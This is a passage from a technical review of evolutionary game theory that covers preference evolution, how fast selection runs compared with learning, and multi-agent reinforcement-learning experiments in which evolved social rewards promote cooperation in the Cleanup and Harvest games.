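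u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

The first term is the player's actual material payoff. The second is the payoff the player would get if the partner did the same thing. The weight κ, which they call the degree of morality, runs from 0 for a purely selfish player to 1 for one who always does what would be best if everyone did it. They link a weight of 1 to Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow.

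The stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity, σ, which is the chance that someone with a rare new preference meets another person who has it. For example, σ is one half if partners are always siblings and each child copies the preferences of one parent at random.

Alger and Weibull (2012) give the proof in a longer version of the article. Suppose almost everyone plays x and a rare newcomer plays y. The newcomer meets an ordinary member of the population with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, so newcomers earn on average

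(1 − σ)·π(y, x) + σ·π(y, y)

This is the utility of a moral player with κ = σ. People with that preference already choose the action that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer who acts differently earns less.

The theorem covers large populations whose members meet in pairs. The players know how common each preference is among the people they are likely to meet, but not their partner's preference. If the moral player always has a single best reply to its own equilibrium behaviour, then the preference with κ = σ is stable against every newcomer who would act differently. To show instability, Alger and Weibull assume that for any action there could be someone committed to it. A preference that leads to just one pattern of behaviour is then unstable if a moral player with κ = σ would not behave that way.

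In the worked example, moral players choose an effort of 2/(3 − κ). With hidden preferences and κ = σ, this gives:

| Chance of meeting one's own type when rare (σ) | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.4444 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.4688 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With σ = 1/3, the outcome is the same as for the altruists whose preferences everyone could see. A rare selfish player still profits from meeting a moral one, earning 0.4726, but gets only 0.4494 in the third of its meetings that are with another selfish player. Its average is 0.4649, less than 0.4688. Selfish players do worse when they meet each other, so their partners don't have to detect or punish selfishness.

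Morality of this kind differs from altruism, although both lead to the same effort here. Suppose two people can each follow convention A or B. They get 2 each if both follow A, 1 each if both follow B, and nothing if they differ. When the partner follows B, an altruist also follows B, because switching alone would hurt them both. A moral player gets utility 1 from B and 2κ from A, and so switches to A if κ is more than one half, even though both players then get nothing.

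Selfishness survives in this model when each person's earnings don't depend on what the other does, because the selfish choice is then also the moral one. If earnings do depend on what the other does, and if further effort brings diminishing returns and selfish players have a single equilibrium, then selfishness can be stable only when σ is zero.

Alger and Weibull compare these predictions with laboratory behaviour. In experiments where selfish players would contribute nothing to a common good, people contributed 38 per cent of their money on average, according to a review they cite. In dictator games, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, people gave about 28 per cent on average. A moral person might give because they would have wanted whoever got the money to share it, before knowing who that would be. In one numerical example, a person with κ = 0.5 and 11 units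 of wealth gives 3 of them, or 27 per cent, to someone who has 1.

That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the figure depends on the wealth levels and on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, and Alger and Weibull chose both for illustration. Giving also varied widely around the average. In the dictator games, 36 per cent of people gave nothing and about 17 per cent gave half. If everyone had the same degree of morality, giving would not vary this much, though it might in a population that had split into several types. A better test would first measure how often people meet others like themselves, and then check whether their generosity matches.

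### Can people tell what others want?

The case for altruism in the worked example depends on partners knowing a player's preferences. But people rarely observe preferences directly, and anyone can claim to be generous. A selfish player who passes for an altruist gets the partner to choose 0.75 and earns 0.4727, the same as if preferences were hidden. If enough people do this, partners can no longer infer altruism from apparent generosity.

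However, keeping up the act may reduce an impostor's payoff. In the worked example, an impostor gains only 0.0039 over an honest altruist, less than 1 per cent of the payoff, so even a small reduction would remove the advantage of faking. In the theft example, an owner who can pass as vengeful saves 3 of 10 units, so the reduction would have to be much larger to remove the advantage. How well a preference resists impostors therefore varies from one game to another.

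Partners also don't need to be right every time. Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as love and hate can commit people to actions that don't serve their immediate interests, and his argument requires only that others can sometimes detect the emotion. To see how much "sometimes" is worth, suppose that a partner in the worked example correctly reads a player's altruism with probability p. Otherwise the partner treats the player as typical of the population, and the player knows which has happened. The stable weight then satisfies

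p(s − a)/(1 − s²) = (1 − p)a, where s = (1 + a)/4

The left side is proportional to the gain from slightly more altruism when the partner notices it, and the right side to the loss when the partner doesn't. The stable weight falls from 0.33 to about 0.15 if partners judge altruism correctly half the time, and to about 0.03 if they do so one time in ten.

Dekel and colleagues study partial observation more generally and find that, for outcomes in which players don't randomise, most of their conclusions still hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent. The exception is that even a very small chance of observation can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium. For example, if everyone follows convention B and preferences are completely hidden, B is stable. But if preferences are occasionally visible, newcomers who follow B with everyone else and switch to A when they recognise each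 other lose nothing and sometimes earn 2 instead of 1. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) tracks how the whole mix of preferences changes over time, using methods that can also accommodate preferences that people observe imperfectly.

Assortative matching is the stronger reply because it doesn't require observation, but it can be faked too. Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given. But if moral people tend to meet each other because they join the same clubs or congregations, a selfish person has a reason to join as well. In the worked example, a selfish player who met only moral partners would earn 0.4727 instead of 0.4649. Assortment is therefore most secure when it comes from something people can't easily choose or imitate, such as shared ancestry or growing up in the same village. That fits generosity towards relatives and neighbours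 better than generosity towards strangers, unless people carry preferences formed at home into dealings with people they will never meet again.

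## How much slower selection must be

The results for altruists and moral players rely on timescale separation, which keeps behaviour at equilibrium while preferences change. Two equations state this assumption more exactly. Let x describe how people behave and p the mix of preferences in the population. Then

dx/dt = f(x, p)

dp/dt = ε·g(x, p)

Here f gives the direction of learning, g gives the direction of selection, and ε is a small number that sets the speed of selection relative to learning. In the limit as ε approaches zero, behaviour is always at an equilibrium x\*(p), where f(x\*(p), p) = 0 and learning no longer changes behaviour. The two equations then reduce to one, dp/dt = ε·g(x\*(p), p), in which preferences p are the only variable.

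This is often a good approximation even when ε isn't close to zero. In the earlier example of two partners choosing their efforts, suppose selection raises the weight on the partner's payoff from 0.300 to 0.301 over a season. The equilibrium effort then rises by about 0.0003. If players close half the gap between their effort and the equilibrium each season, they trail the equilibrium by about 0.0003, out of an effort of 0.74.

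But this works only if each mix of preferences has a single equilibrium and learning leads to it. With several equilibria, p alone doesn't determine x, and an equilibrium that people have followed for generations can disappear. If behaviour cycles or otherwise fails to settle, there may be no x\*(p) for it to follow, however slow selection is.

### Slow drift and sudden change

Sandholm (2001), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, studied the case of several equilibria. In his model, a large population repeatedly plays a game with two strategies, A and B. Each strategy has a material payoff that depends on x, the share of people choosing A. Each person also has a bias, a fixed liking for A that may be negative. People choose A if

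payoff to A + bias ≥ payoff to B

Which biases spread depends only on material payoffs. If A earns more than B, every bias that leads its carrier to choose A becomes more common at the same percentage rate. People need to know how many others choose A, but not what anyone else prefers.

Sandholm first considers games in which a strategy becomes less attractive as more people choose it, such as the hawk-dove game. If strategy A earns more than strategy B, people with a liking for A become more common. This makes A less profitable, so some people who only just preferred it switch to B. Behaviour changes smoothly, and more slowly than if selection acted on the strategies directly. It approaches the point where A and B earn the same. At that point, everyone with any liking for A chooses A, everyone with any liking for B chooses B, and no bias has died out.

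In coordination games, a strategy becomes more attractive as more people choose it, and the result can be very different. Suppose that people meet at random and earn 1 if they follow the same convention and nothing otherwise. A then earns x on average and B earns 1 − x. The population begins with three groups:

| Group | Bias towards A | Share at start | Share when A falls to 40% | Choice just before the switch | Choice just after |
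|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Above 1 | 10% | 8.9% | A | A |
| Leaning towards A | Spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4 | 35% | 31.1% | A | B |
| Always B | Below −1 | 55% | 60% | B | B |

At the start, 45 per cent choose A. B earns 0.1 more, which isn't enough to make anyone who leans towards A choose B. Suppose a payoff advantage of 0.1 lets a group grow 1 per cent faster per generation. A's share then takes about 14 generations to fall from 45 to 40 per cent.

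When A's share is 40 per cent, B earns 0.2 more than A, and the people with the weakest leaning towards A switch. Each 1 per cent of the population that switches raises B's advantage by another 0.02, which leads a further 3.1 per cent to switch. The whole leaning group therefore switches, and A's share drops from 40 to 8.9 per cent as quickly as people can learn, without any change in their preferences.

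Whether this happens depends on how similar people's biases are. Sandholm's equation for the speed of change is

speed of change in x = speed if selection acted on strategies directly / (1 − L·d)

L, which is 2 in this example, is how much A's relative payoff rises per unit increase in x, and d is the density of biases among people who are almost indifferent. Each switch causes L·d further switches. When L·d reaches 1, continuous adjustment can no longer keep the population at equilibrium, and behaviour has to jump.

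If the leaning group's biases were spread from 0.2 to 1 instead, each switch would cause only 0.78 further switches. When the first people switched, A would decline 4.5 times as fast as under direct selection, but it would not jump.

Sandholm proves that a starting distribution of biases and a starting equilibrium determine exactly one path for preferences and behaviour. The proof is difficult because the model tracks a whole distribution and the growth rate of a bias changes abruptly when the people who have it switch actions. He reduces the problem to two variables, the bias at which people are indifferent and the total growth so far of the biases on one side of it. For coordination games, he also assumes that people stay at a stable equilibrium as long as it exists, then move to the next stable one in the direction learning takes them. His theorem requires a smooth distribution of biases,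 so it does not strictly cover the example, where the distribution has sharp edges. If those edges were slightly rounded, the drop would come at nearly the same point.

He also checks whether the result depends on infinitely fast learning, by capping how quickly behaviour can change. If at most 10 per cent of the population could switch per generation, A's collapse in the example would take about three generations instead of happening instantly. As the cap rises, the path approaches the original one. The equilibrium disappears with or without the cap, so slower learning turns the sudden jump into a rapid decline.

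The example also challenges the idea that preferences determine behaviour and behaviour determines fitness. The starting preferences also allow a second stable equilibrium, in which only 10 per cent choose A. People who lean towards A earn 0.45 in the first equilibrium, less than those who always choose B. In the second, they choose B too and earn 0.9, the same as those who always choose it. The fitness of leaning towards A therefore depends on the population's history as well as its present preferences.

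Sandholm suggests that his model might help explain political revolutions. The economist Timur Kuran had modelled the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and the eastern European revolutions of 1989 as rapid changes in behaviour that followed small shifts in preferences. Kuran took those shifts as given, while in Sandholm's model they can result from the payoffs to earlier behaviour. Sandholm does not test this against historical evidence, but his model implies that a sudden change in behaviour is weak evidence of a sudden change in preferences.

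### How long a partner needs to adjust

In Sandholm's game, people respond to the behaviour of the whole population, which is still there after they have learned, but the altruists in the effort example have to respond to a particular partner, who may leave before they have learned.

Those altruists resist selfish newcomers because they reduce their effort when a partner is selfish. Let s now be the share of a partnership that passes before the altruist adjusts. A selfish newcomer earns 0.4727 during that time and 0.4649 afterwards, so its average is

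0.4727s + 0.4649(1 − s)

Altruists earn 0.4688 with each other. The selfish newcomer earns more than that once s is above about one half. For example, if the altruist needs ten meetings to adjust, selfishness spreads unless partnerships last at least twenty meetings.

This simplifies the learning considerably. The altruist changes nothing until a certain moment and then moves straight to the new equilibrium, while the newcomer plays its best reply throughout. Two altruists also start at their own equilibrium without any learning. Gradual learning would change the threshold somewhat. If an altruist closed a tenth of the remaining gap after each meeting, partnerships would need to last at least 17 meetings. The threshold is also specific to this game, where the payoffs are close together.

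The calculation shows that learning has to be fast compared with the length of a relationship as well as with the pace of selection. Even if preferences take ten thousand years to change, altruists who meet each partner only three times never get the chance to respond.

Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, simulated this problem with learners who start without knowing how to play. Pairs stay together for T rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Each player inherits four numbers, the rewards it feels after mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting its partner and mutual defection. After each round, the player adds the reward, scaled by a learning rate, to its running value for the action it took. It usually chooses the action with the higher value. The learning rate falls over time, so the early rounds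 matter most. A player's number of offspring depends on its material payoffs, not on the rewards it feels.

A pair can settle on a single outcome only if both partners find it rewarding. Some pairs have more than one such outcome. For example, two players whose rewards have the same signs as the material payoffs may both learn to cooperate or both learn to defect, depending on chance in the early rounds. No general formula gives the probability of each outcome, although these probabilities affect which rewards selection favours.

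Dridi and Akçay compared four types of reward mathematically, assuming that learning had time to settle. Purely selfish players were never evolutionarily stable. Players with realistic rewards could always invade them, because realistic players learned to defect against selfish partners but could learn to cooperate with each other. Players who found only their own cooperation rewarding could survive only alongside realistic ones.

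They then let all four rewards evolve freely in simulations with T = 150. Two broad kinds of preference did well:

- Conditionally cooperative players found mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant. As b rose relative to c, cooperation became more common.
- Selfish players found defection rewarding and cooperation unpleasant. They were the prevailing type for roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the time, whatever the benefit of cooperation.

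The average rewards did not match fitness. They were highest for mutual defection, followed by exploiting the partner and then mutual cooperation, although mutual defection has only the third-highest material payoff of the four outcomes.

With T = 50, the results were essentially the same. With T = 10, selfish preferences were the most common at every ratio of benefit to cost that Dridi and Akçay tried. Selfish players can learn only to defect, so they learn it quickly. Conditional cooperators have to find out whom they are playing with, and in ten rounds they don't learn to defect against selfish partners fast enough. This is the same weakness as in the effort example. The minimum relationship length for these learners is therefore somewhere between 10 and 50 rounds, but a different learning rate would change that range.

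More time doesn't guarantee more mutual cooperation, however. In another set of simulations, rewards depended on the material payoffs to both players. When the benefit of cooperation was high enough, players evolved a concern for their partners, but mutual cooperation did not become more frequent. Many players found all four outcomes rewarding, so a pair could settle into one partner cooperating and the other not.

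### When selection comes after a few encounters

*Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) varies the speed of selection directly by changing how many games are played between one reproduction and the next. The model has a population of 100 individuals, who have no preferences and don't learn. Each inherits one of two strategies. Random pairs play a set number of games, and then one individual is chosen to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its payoff. Its copy replaces someone chosen at random, and all payoffs go back to zero. The standard theory assumes that the number of games is very large, so that everyone's payoff is close to its average.

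With only one game between reproductions, the payoffs from meeting one's own type have no effect. If both players use strategy 1, strategy 1 gains a copy whether they earned a lot or almost nothing. Only games between different types matter, and the type that earns more in them wins.

Roca and colleagues show how bad the outcome can be with the Harmony game, in which there is no conflict of interest:

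| | Against strategy 1 | Against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 1 | 0.25 |
| Strategy 2 earns | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Against any given opponent, strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 would, and it takes over when selection is slow. But when the two meet, strategy 2 earns 0.75 and strategy 1 earns 0.25, so strategy 2 is three times as likely to reproduce. With one game between reproductions, strategy 2 takes over unless almost everybody starts with strategy 1, and the population ends up earning 0.01 per game instead of 1.

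About ten games between reproductions were enough to restore the standard result here, but other games needed more. In the stag hunt, two people can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. The standard result, which assumes slow selection, is that the population ends up hunting stag if at least 49 per cent do so at the start. With one game between reproductions, the population always tends towards hare, and the standard result returned only at about a hundred games. In the snowdrift game, the two strategies should coexist, with about 19 per cent using the cooperative one. A hundred games kept the population near that mixture for a long time, but with five, the cooperative strategy drifted towards extinction.

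Roca and colleagues gave everyone some fitness from other sources to check whether these results come from letting only a few individuals earn anything before each reproduction. When this contributed about as much as the game did, the shift in the stag hunt was smaller but still clear. When it contributed at least ten times as much, the game hardly mattered and selection became random at every speed.

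The altruists in the effort example have the same problem as strategy 1 in the Harmony game. With either type of partner, they earn more than a selfish player would, but they earn less than any selfish partner they meet (0.4463 against 0.4649). If selection were so fast that people copied whichever of two partners had just done better, selfishness would spread even if altruists learned instantly.

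This matters more for culture than for genes. Roca and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly to social and cultural change, where people may copy others after only a few encounters. They selected strategies rather than preferences, so their numbers don't apply directly to two-speed models. But anyone who models culture as the slow process needs a reason to think that people judge success over many encounters before copying others.

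### Behaviour that keeps moving

Slower selection helps when learning is heading towards an equilibrium it hasn't yet reached, but not when preferences and behaviour keep changing in response to each other. *Cyclical behavior of evolutionary dynamics in coordination games with changing payoffs* (Loginov, 2021) analyses a two-speed model in which people always want to do what others are doing, but the more popular choice gradually loses its appeal. This slow change can be in the payoffs or in people's preferences, and it is caused by popularity itself rather than by some people being more successful than others.

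For example, suppose a town has two cafés, A and B. A person's advantage from choosing A is p + 2x − 1, where x is the share of people who go there and p is how much people like A compared with B. At first p = 1 and everyone goes to A. People slowly tire of it, so p falls by 0.01 a week. They keep going to A for the company until p falls below −1, after about 200 weeks. Then everyone moves to B, people begin to tire of B, and about 200 weeks later they all move back. If tastes changed at half the speed, each café would stay popular for twice as long, but people would still keep switching between them.

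Loginov finds that the outcome depends on how people adjust their behaviour. If they move towards the best choice given what others are doing, with or without occasional mistakes, preferences and behaviour approach a closed cycle. If their choices are noisy enough, the cycle disappears and the population settles at a steady state. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard rule in which strategies grow in proportion to their success, the population spirals outwards without limit. The formula for the slow process is the same in every case, so a two-speed model must specify what kind of learning the fast process uses.

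Behaviour can also keep moving while preferences stay fixed. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) reviews research on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When players continuously adjust their strategies towards higher payoffs, their behaviour can cycle. When they adjust in separate steps, it can become chaotic or move further and further from equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so whenever one learns to win, the other has a reason to change.

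Selection could still work on such players if it responded to their average payoff over many cycles. That average would have to be the same wherever learning began, or chance would again affect which preferences spread. The equilibrium x\*(p) would then no longer describe what people do at any particular time.

### When people must also learn the game

In most of these models, people learn what to do, but they already know how actions lead to payoffs. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) extends the indirect evolutionary approach to people who must learn this from experience, and who may be unable to consider the right answer. Each person has a model of the world with some unknown quantities. They choose the values that best fit what they observe, and act in their own interest given those beliefs. Which models spread depends on the payoffs people actually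 receive.

In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price exceeds the cost of making a unit by 12 minus total output. Two firms that understand this each produce 4 units and earn 16. Now suppose one firm wrongly believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5 instead of 1. It produces more, and its rival, which understands the market, responds by producing less, until they settle at 6 and 3 units. The mistaken firm then earns 18, and its rival earns 9.

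Experience doesn't correct the firm's mistake. The price is 3 above cost on average, and the firm concludes from this that demand is weak and that the price would be only 7.5 above cost if nobody produced anything. This fits its observations perfectly, since 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. As with altruism and spite, the error helps the firm by changing the other player's behaviour. It has no such advantage if the rival can't tell which kind of firm it faces.

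He and Libgober assume, citing Sandholm, that the shares of the population holding different models change much more slowly than beliefs and behaviour settle. This condition is more demanding than the one in the effort example, because people need enough experience to estimate how the world works as well as to find a good response to it. The world must also stay the same while they learn. When the game can change, He and Libgober assume each version lasts long enough for people to form new beliefs and adjust their behaviour.

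Because beliefs also depend on whom people have met, one model can do better than another against every type of opponent while it is common, but do worse on average when the other is common. Fixed preferences can't produce this reversal. It can happen here because people with the second model learn something more useful from meeting each other than from meeting everybody else. If the second model spread faster than its holders could revise their beliefs, they would still be acting on what they had learned when they were rare, and might lose the advantage that being common should have given them.

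## Evolved social rewards in Wang and colleagues' simulations

Learning is harder when players have to discover a game by moving around in it, and when the harm they do to the group appears only later. Wang and colleagues simulated such games to test whether selection could supply a reward that leads learners to cooperate. When players pursued only their own payoff, their groups ended up earning about zero in one game. In the other, they ate everything as fast as they could and left nothing to grow back.

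### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games take place on a grid, last 1,000 steps and have five players. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and can see only the 15-by-15 block of squares around it. It can also fine another player, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other player's.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. Waste gradually fills the water and slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each episode starts above that level, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so each player does best by waiting in the field while others clean, but if all five wait, none of them earns anything.

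In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give the rates for their version of the game, from which the average waits follow:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
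| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Eating the last apple in a patch earns a reward of 1 and destroys the patch. But a player who leaves it may gain nothing, because someone else can eat it.

Impatience makes this worse, because the learners in Wang and colleagues' simulations discount future reward by 1 per cent per step. An apple 200 steps away is worth only 13 per cent as much to them as one available now. A lone forager this impatient might also overharvest, so the games combine a conflict between players with the difficulty of learning from distant consequences.

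Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas by training players who could only cooperate or only defect. In Harvest, they stopped some players from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took away some players' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. For each possible number of cooperators among the other players, they compared what one more player earned by cooperating with what it earned by defecting. In both games, everyone did better if all cooperated than if all defected, but an individual could still gain by defecting.

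The size of the group partly determines how badly selfish learners do. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, ran Cleanup with only two players. In all ten runs with selfish pairs, one player ended up cleaning while the other mostly ate. Together they earned 0.12 per step, more than nothing but well below the 0.31 that the best pairs earned.

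### Guilt and envy set by hand

Hughes and colleagues first tried to solve these games with a reward they wrote themselves. They adapted a model of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain behaviour in laboratory games. The reward to player i on each step is

u<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(e<sub>j</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub>, 0)

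Here r<sub>i</sub> is the player's payoff on that step, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other players j. A player's e is a running total of its payoffs in which older payoffs count less, so players who eat at different times can still compare themselves. The weight α is roughly envy, the penalty for being behind, and β is roughly guilt, the penalty for being ahead.

The best values Hughes and colleagues found were α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even this small guilt weight, β, can have a large effect because the penalty recurs on every step while the gap lasts. If the running total fades by 2.5 per cent per step, an extra apple adds about 0.05 × 40 = 2 in guilt for a player who stays ahead of everyone, which is twice the reward from the apple.

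Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty players, two regularly cleaned and the group ate many apples. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious player out of five could keep the apples growing by fining those who took too many, though the fines wasted much of the group's gains. In both games, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy, so this kind of reward helps partly by giving players an immediate reason to avoid a distant loss.

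A short calculation shows why guilt needs company. Suppose that cooperators earn c in the short run, defectors earn d, which is more, and a share p of the group cooperates. The average payoff is d − (d − c)p. A defector who feels guilt about being above the average therefore gets

d − β(d − c)p

This is less than c only if βp is greater than 1. Here β is the total weight of guilt, like the 2 above, rather than the weight per step. With β = 2, cooperation is more rewarding only if more than half the group already cooperates. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that others can easily exploit their guilty players, and they leave open whether evolution could produce inequity aversion in learners like these.

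### A reward with fourteen numbers

Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-written formula with a small neural network whose weights evolve. A player's total reward is its payoff from the game plus an intrinsic reward:

r<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub><sup>E</sup> + u<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub>)

u<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub>) = v<sup>T</sup>σ(W<sup>T</sup>f<sub>i</sub> + b)

The list f<sub>i</sub> contains one number for each of the five players, with player i's own number first. The weights W combine these into two sums, and b shifts each sum up or down. The function σ replaces negative results with zero, and v determines how much each result adds to or subtracts from the reward. The preference therefore consists of 14 numbers: ten in W, two in b and two in v.

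This can express several kinds of social preference. If a sum is the total the other players received and v gives it a positive weight, the player enjoys their success. If a sum is the player's own number minus the others' average and v gives it a negative weight, the player feels something like guilt.

Wang and colleagues tried two versions of f. In the backward-looking version, each number is a fading total of a player's recent payoffs:

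e<sub>j</sub>(t) = 0.975·e<sub>j</sub>(t − 1) + r<sub>j</sub><sup>E</sup>(t)

An apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. In the forward-looking version, each number is a player's own learned estimate of its future payoffs.

The fast loop trains 50 learners, each with a policy network that selects its actions. Five of them play in each episode, and 500 episodes run in parallel. Reinforcement learning adjusts each policy network to increase the total reward, including the intrinsic part.

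**The slow loop.** Fitness depends only on the payoff from the game, which is apples eaten minus the costs of fines. After episode n, with payoff R<sub>n</sub>, it becomes

F<sub>n</sub> = 0.999·F<sub>n−1</sub> + 0.001·R<sub>n</sub>

Selection copies the more successful networks and sometimes raises or lowers their reward weights by 0.1. It also adjusts how fast each learner learns and how much it explores.

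### What produced cooperation

Wang and colleagues varied who used each reward network and who played with whom. Under random matching, any five learners could play together. Under assortative matching, learners played with others who had recently been about as cooperative as they were. Wang and colleagues measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how many steps a learner had spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far a learner's payoff fell below the group average.

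They also tried a shared arrangement, in which the reward networks form a separate population. In each episode, all five players use the same reward network but different policy networks. Policy networks still spread according to individual payoffs, while reward networks spread according to the five players' total payoff. Selecting a trait by the success of the whole group that carries it is called group-level selection.

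The results with backward-looking rewards were:

| Reward network | Matching | What selects the reward network | Group payoff in Cleanup | Group payoff in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| One per player | Random | Individual payoff | No better than without a network | Moderately better |
| One per player | Assortative | Individual payoff | Very high | Very high |
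| Shared | Random | Group payoff | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

The shared networks also did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-set rewards.

Even with two speeds, the evolved rewards were mostly selfish when each player had its own reward network and met others at random. A player whose reward led it to clean would have produced food for four others, who could eat more of it than the cleaner did. This result matches earlier ones for hidden preferences, where selfishness spreads if people meet at random.

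Assortative matching was not enough by itself either. A player who cleans more meets better partners in the next episode, but reinforcement learning uses only the reward from the current one. Even in a group of five cleaners, each player could therefore learn to stay in the field. Adding a social reward gave players a reason to clean during the episode, and assortative matching kept selfish players from outcompeting them.

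Wang and colleagues present the shared network as a way to achieve cooperation without sorting the players, but it sorts the rewards completely, because a new reward network always plays with copies of itself. In Alger and Weibull's model of moral preferences, this corresponds to an index of assortativity of 1. Selecting on the group's total payoff may also matter less than it seems. If all five players use the same network, their average individual payoff is one fifth of the total, so selecting on either measure would favour much the same networks.

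Sharing the network also rules out the newcomer that threatened altruism in the earlier models, because no player can keep a selfish reward while the other four have a cooperative one. The result therefore shows that a cooperative reward can evolve once a group shares it, but not how the group comes to share it or what would stop someone from opting out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network could represent a cultural norm, whose fitness depends on the groups that hold it. They also compare the network to plasmids, pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from one another.

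### Looking back or looking ahead

Backward-looking rewards generally worked better than forward-looking ones. Shared networks with forward-looking rewards did better than no network, but were less stable and usually earned less than those with backward-looking rewards. In Harvest, they also led to more fines and less equal payoffs. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that forward-looking rewards are useful only after players have learned to predict their own payoffs, whereas backward-looking rewards can use actual payoffs from the start.

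Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their forward-looking reward uses the discounted payoffs that players actually go on to receive in an episode, rather than a prediction. For two players it is

u = (αR<sub>self</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)R<sub>other</sub><sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The weight α measures selfishness, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, a player assigns a value of 2.2 to receiving 9 while its partner receives 1, and a value of 5 to an even split of 5 each. Both players cleaned in nine out of ten runs, compared with two out of ten for pairs using Hughes and colleagues' formula. Wei and colleagues set the weights by searching for good values separately in each game, so their result shows that such a reward can produce cooperation, but not whether it would evolve.

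How much of the map players can see also matters. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse players on versions of both games. When everyone could see the whole map, including an estimate of each player's future prospects helped. A player who has just cleaned looks poor if only past payoffs count, although apples will soon grow for it too. When players could see only a 15-by-15 window, including the same estimate made cooperation collapse. Wang and colleagues calculated their estimates differently, but their players also had a 15-by-15 window, so their forward-looking rewards may have suffered from a similar problem.

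### What the evolved rewards contained

The best shared networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in v was close to zero, so only one of the two sums affected the reward much. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple preference, in which players only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, which they think may have helped prevent other players from eating too many apples.

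Weights with opposite signs can make players prefer that the group eat a moderate amount. Suppose the intrinsic reward is S − 2·max(S − 10, 0), where S is the group's recent payoffs. The reward rises until S reaches 10 and then falls, so players enjoy seeing the group eat up to that point and dislike seeing it eat more. This function is an illustration, not the one that evolved.

The weights in W tended to be positive but otherwise arbitrary. A sum with only positive weights can't measure how far ahead one player is of another, so neither sum alone works like guilt or envy. In Cleanup, where only one sum mattered, the evolved reward was closer to goodwill towards the group than to a dislike of inequality. Moving a network evolved in one game to the other would be a better test of whether the games require different preferences.

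### How far apart the two speeds were

Selection in these simulations was slower than learning, but it began before learning had finished. Networks could evolve only after a burn-in period of 4 million steps, or 4,000 episodes. Fitness is a slow moving average, so a single episode changes it very little, and old results take about 690 episodes to lose half their weight. By the end of the burn-in, a network's starting score counts for only about 2 per cent of its fitness. This makes selection less sensitive to chance outcomes in a few encounters, which distorted the results in Roca and colleagues' fast-selection models.

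After the burn-in, evolution and learning ran at the same time. When selection copied a successful player, the copy also inherited the policy network that player had trained. Biologists call such inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Genes don't transmit what an animal has learned, though people can copy skills as well as values.

Inherited learning changes what fitness measures. In the basic two-speed model, a learner's behaviour reflects only its own reward, but here it also reflects all the rewards its ancestors learned under. A reward network could do well because the policies it is paired with already cooperate, even if beginners couldn't learn to cooperate from it. Training new learners from scratch with the final reward networks would test this.

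The shared arrangement weakens the connection further because policy networks keep switching reward networks, so most of what the players do in an episode comes from learning under other reward networks. The players receive their latest intrinsic reward as an input, so they may be able to adjust during an episode. But the group's payoff is still a noisy measure of any one reward network's quality, and selection can pick out the better ones only by averaging over many episodes.

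Wang and colleagues reported the final weights after 150 million steps. If each change restarts the burn-in period, there was time for at most 37 rounds of selection. They didn't vary the burn-in or the speed of the moving average, so their results don't show how slow selection has to be.

### When random matching is enough

A later model did vary the time available for learning, and in it social preferences can evolve without assortment. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) studied pairs who play many rounds together. Each player's strategy sets its chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. At each learning step, the player considers a slightly different strategy and decides whether to adopt it.

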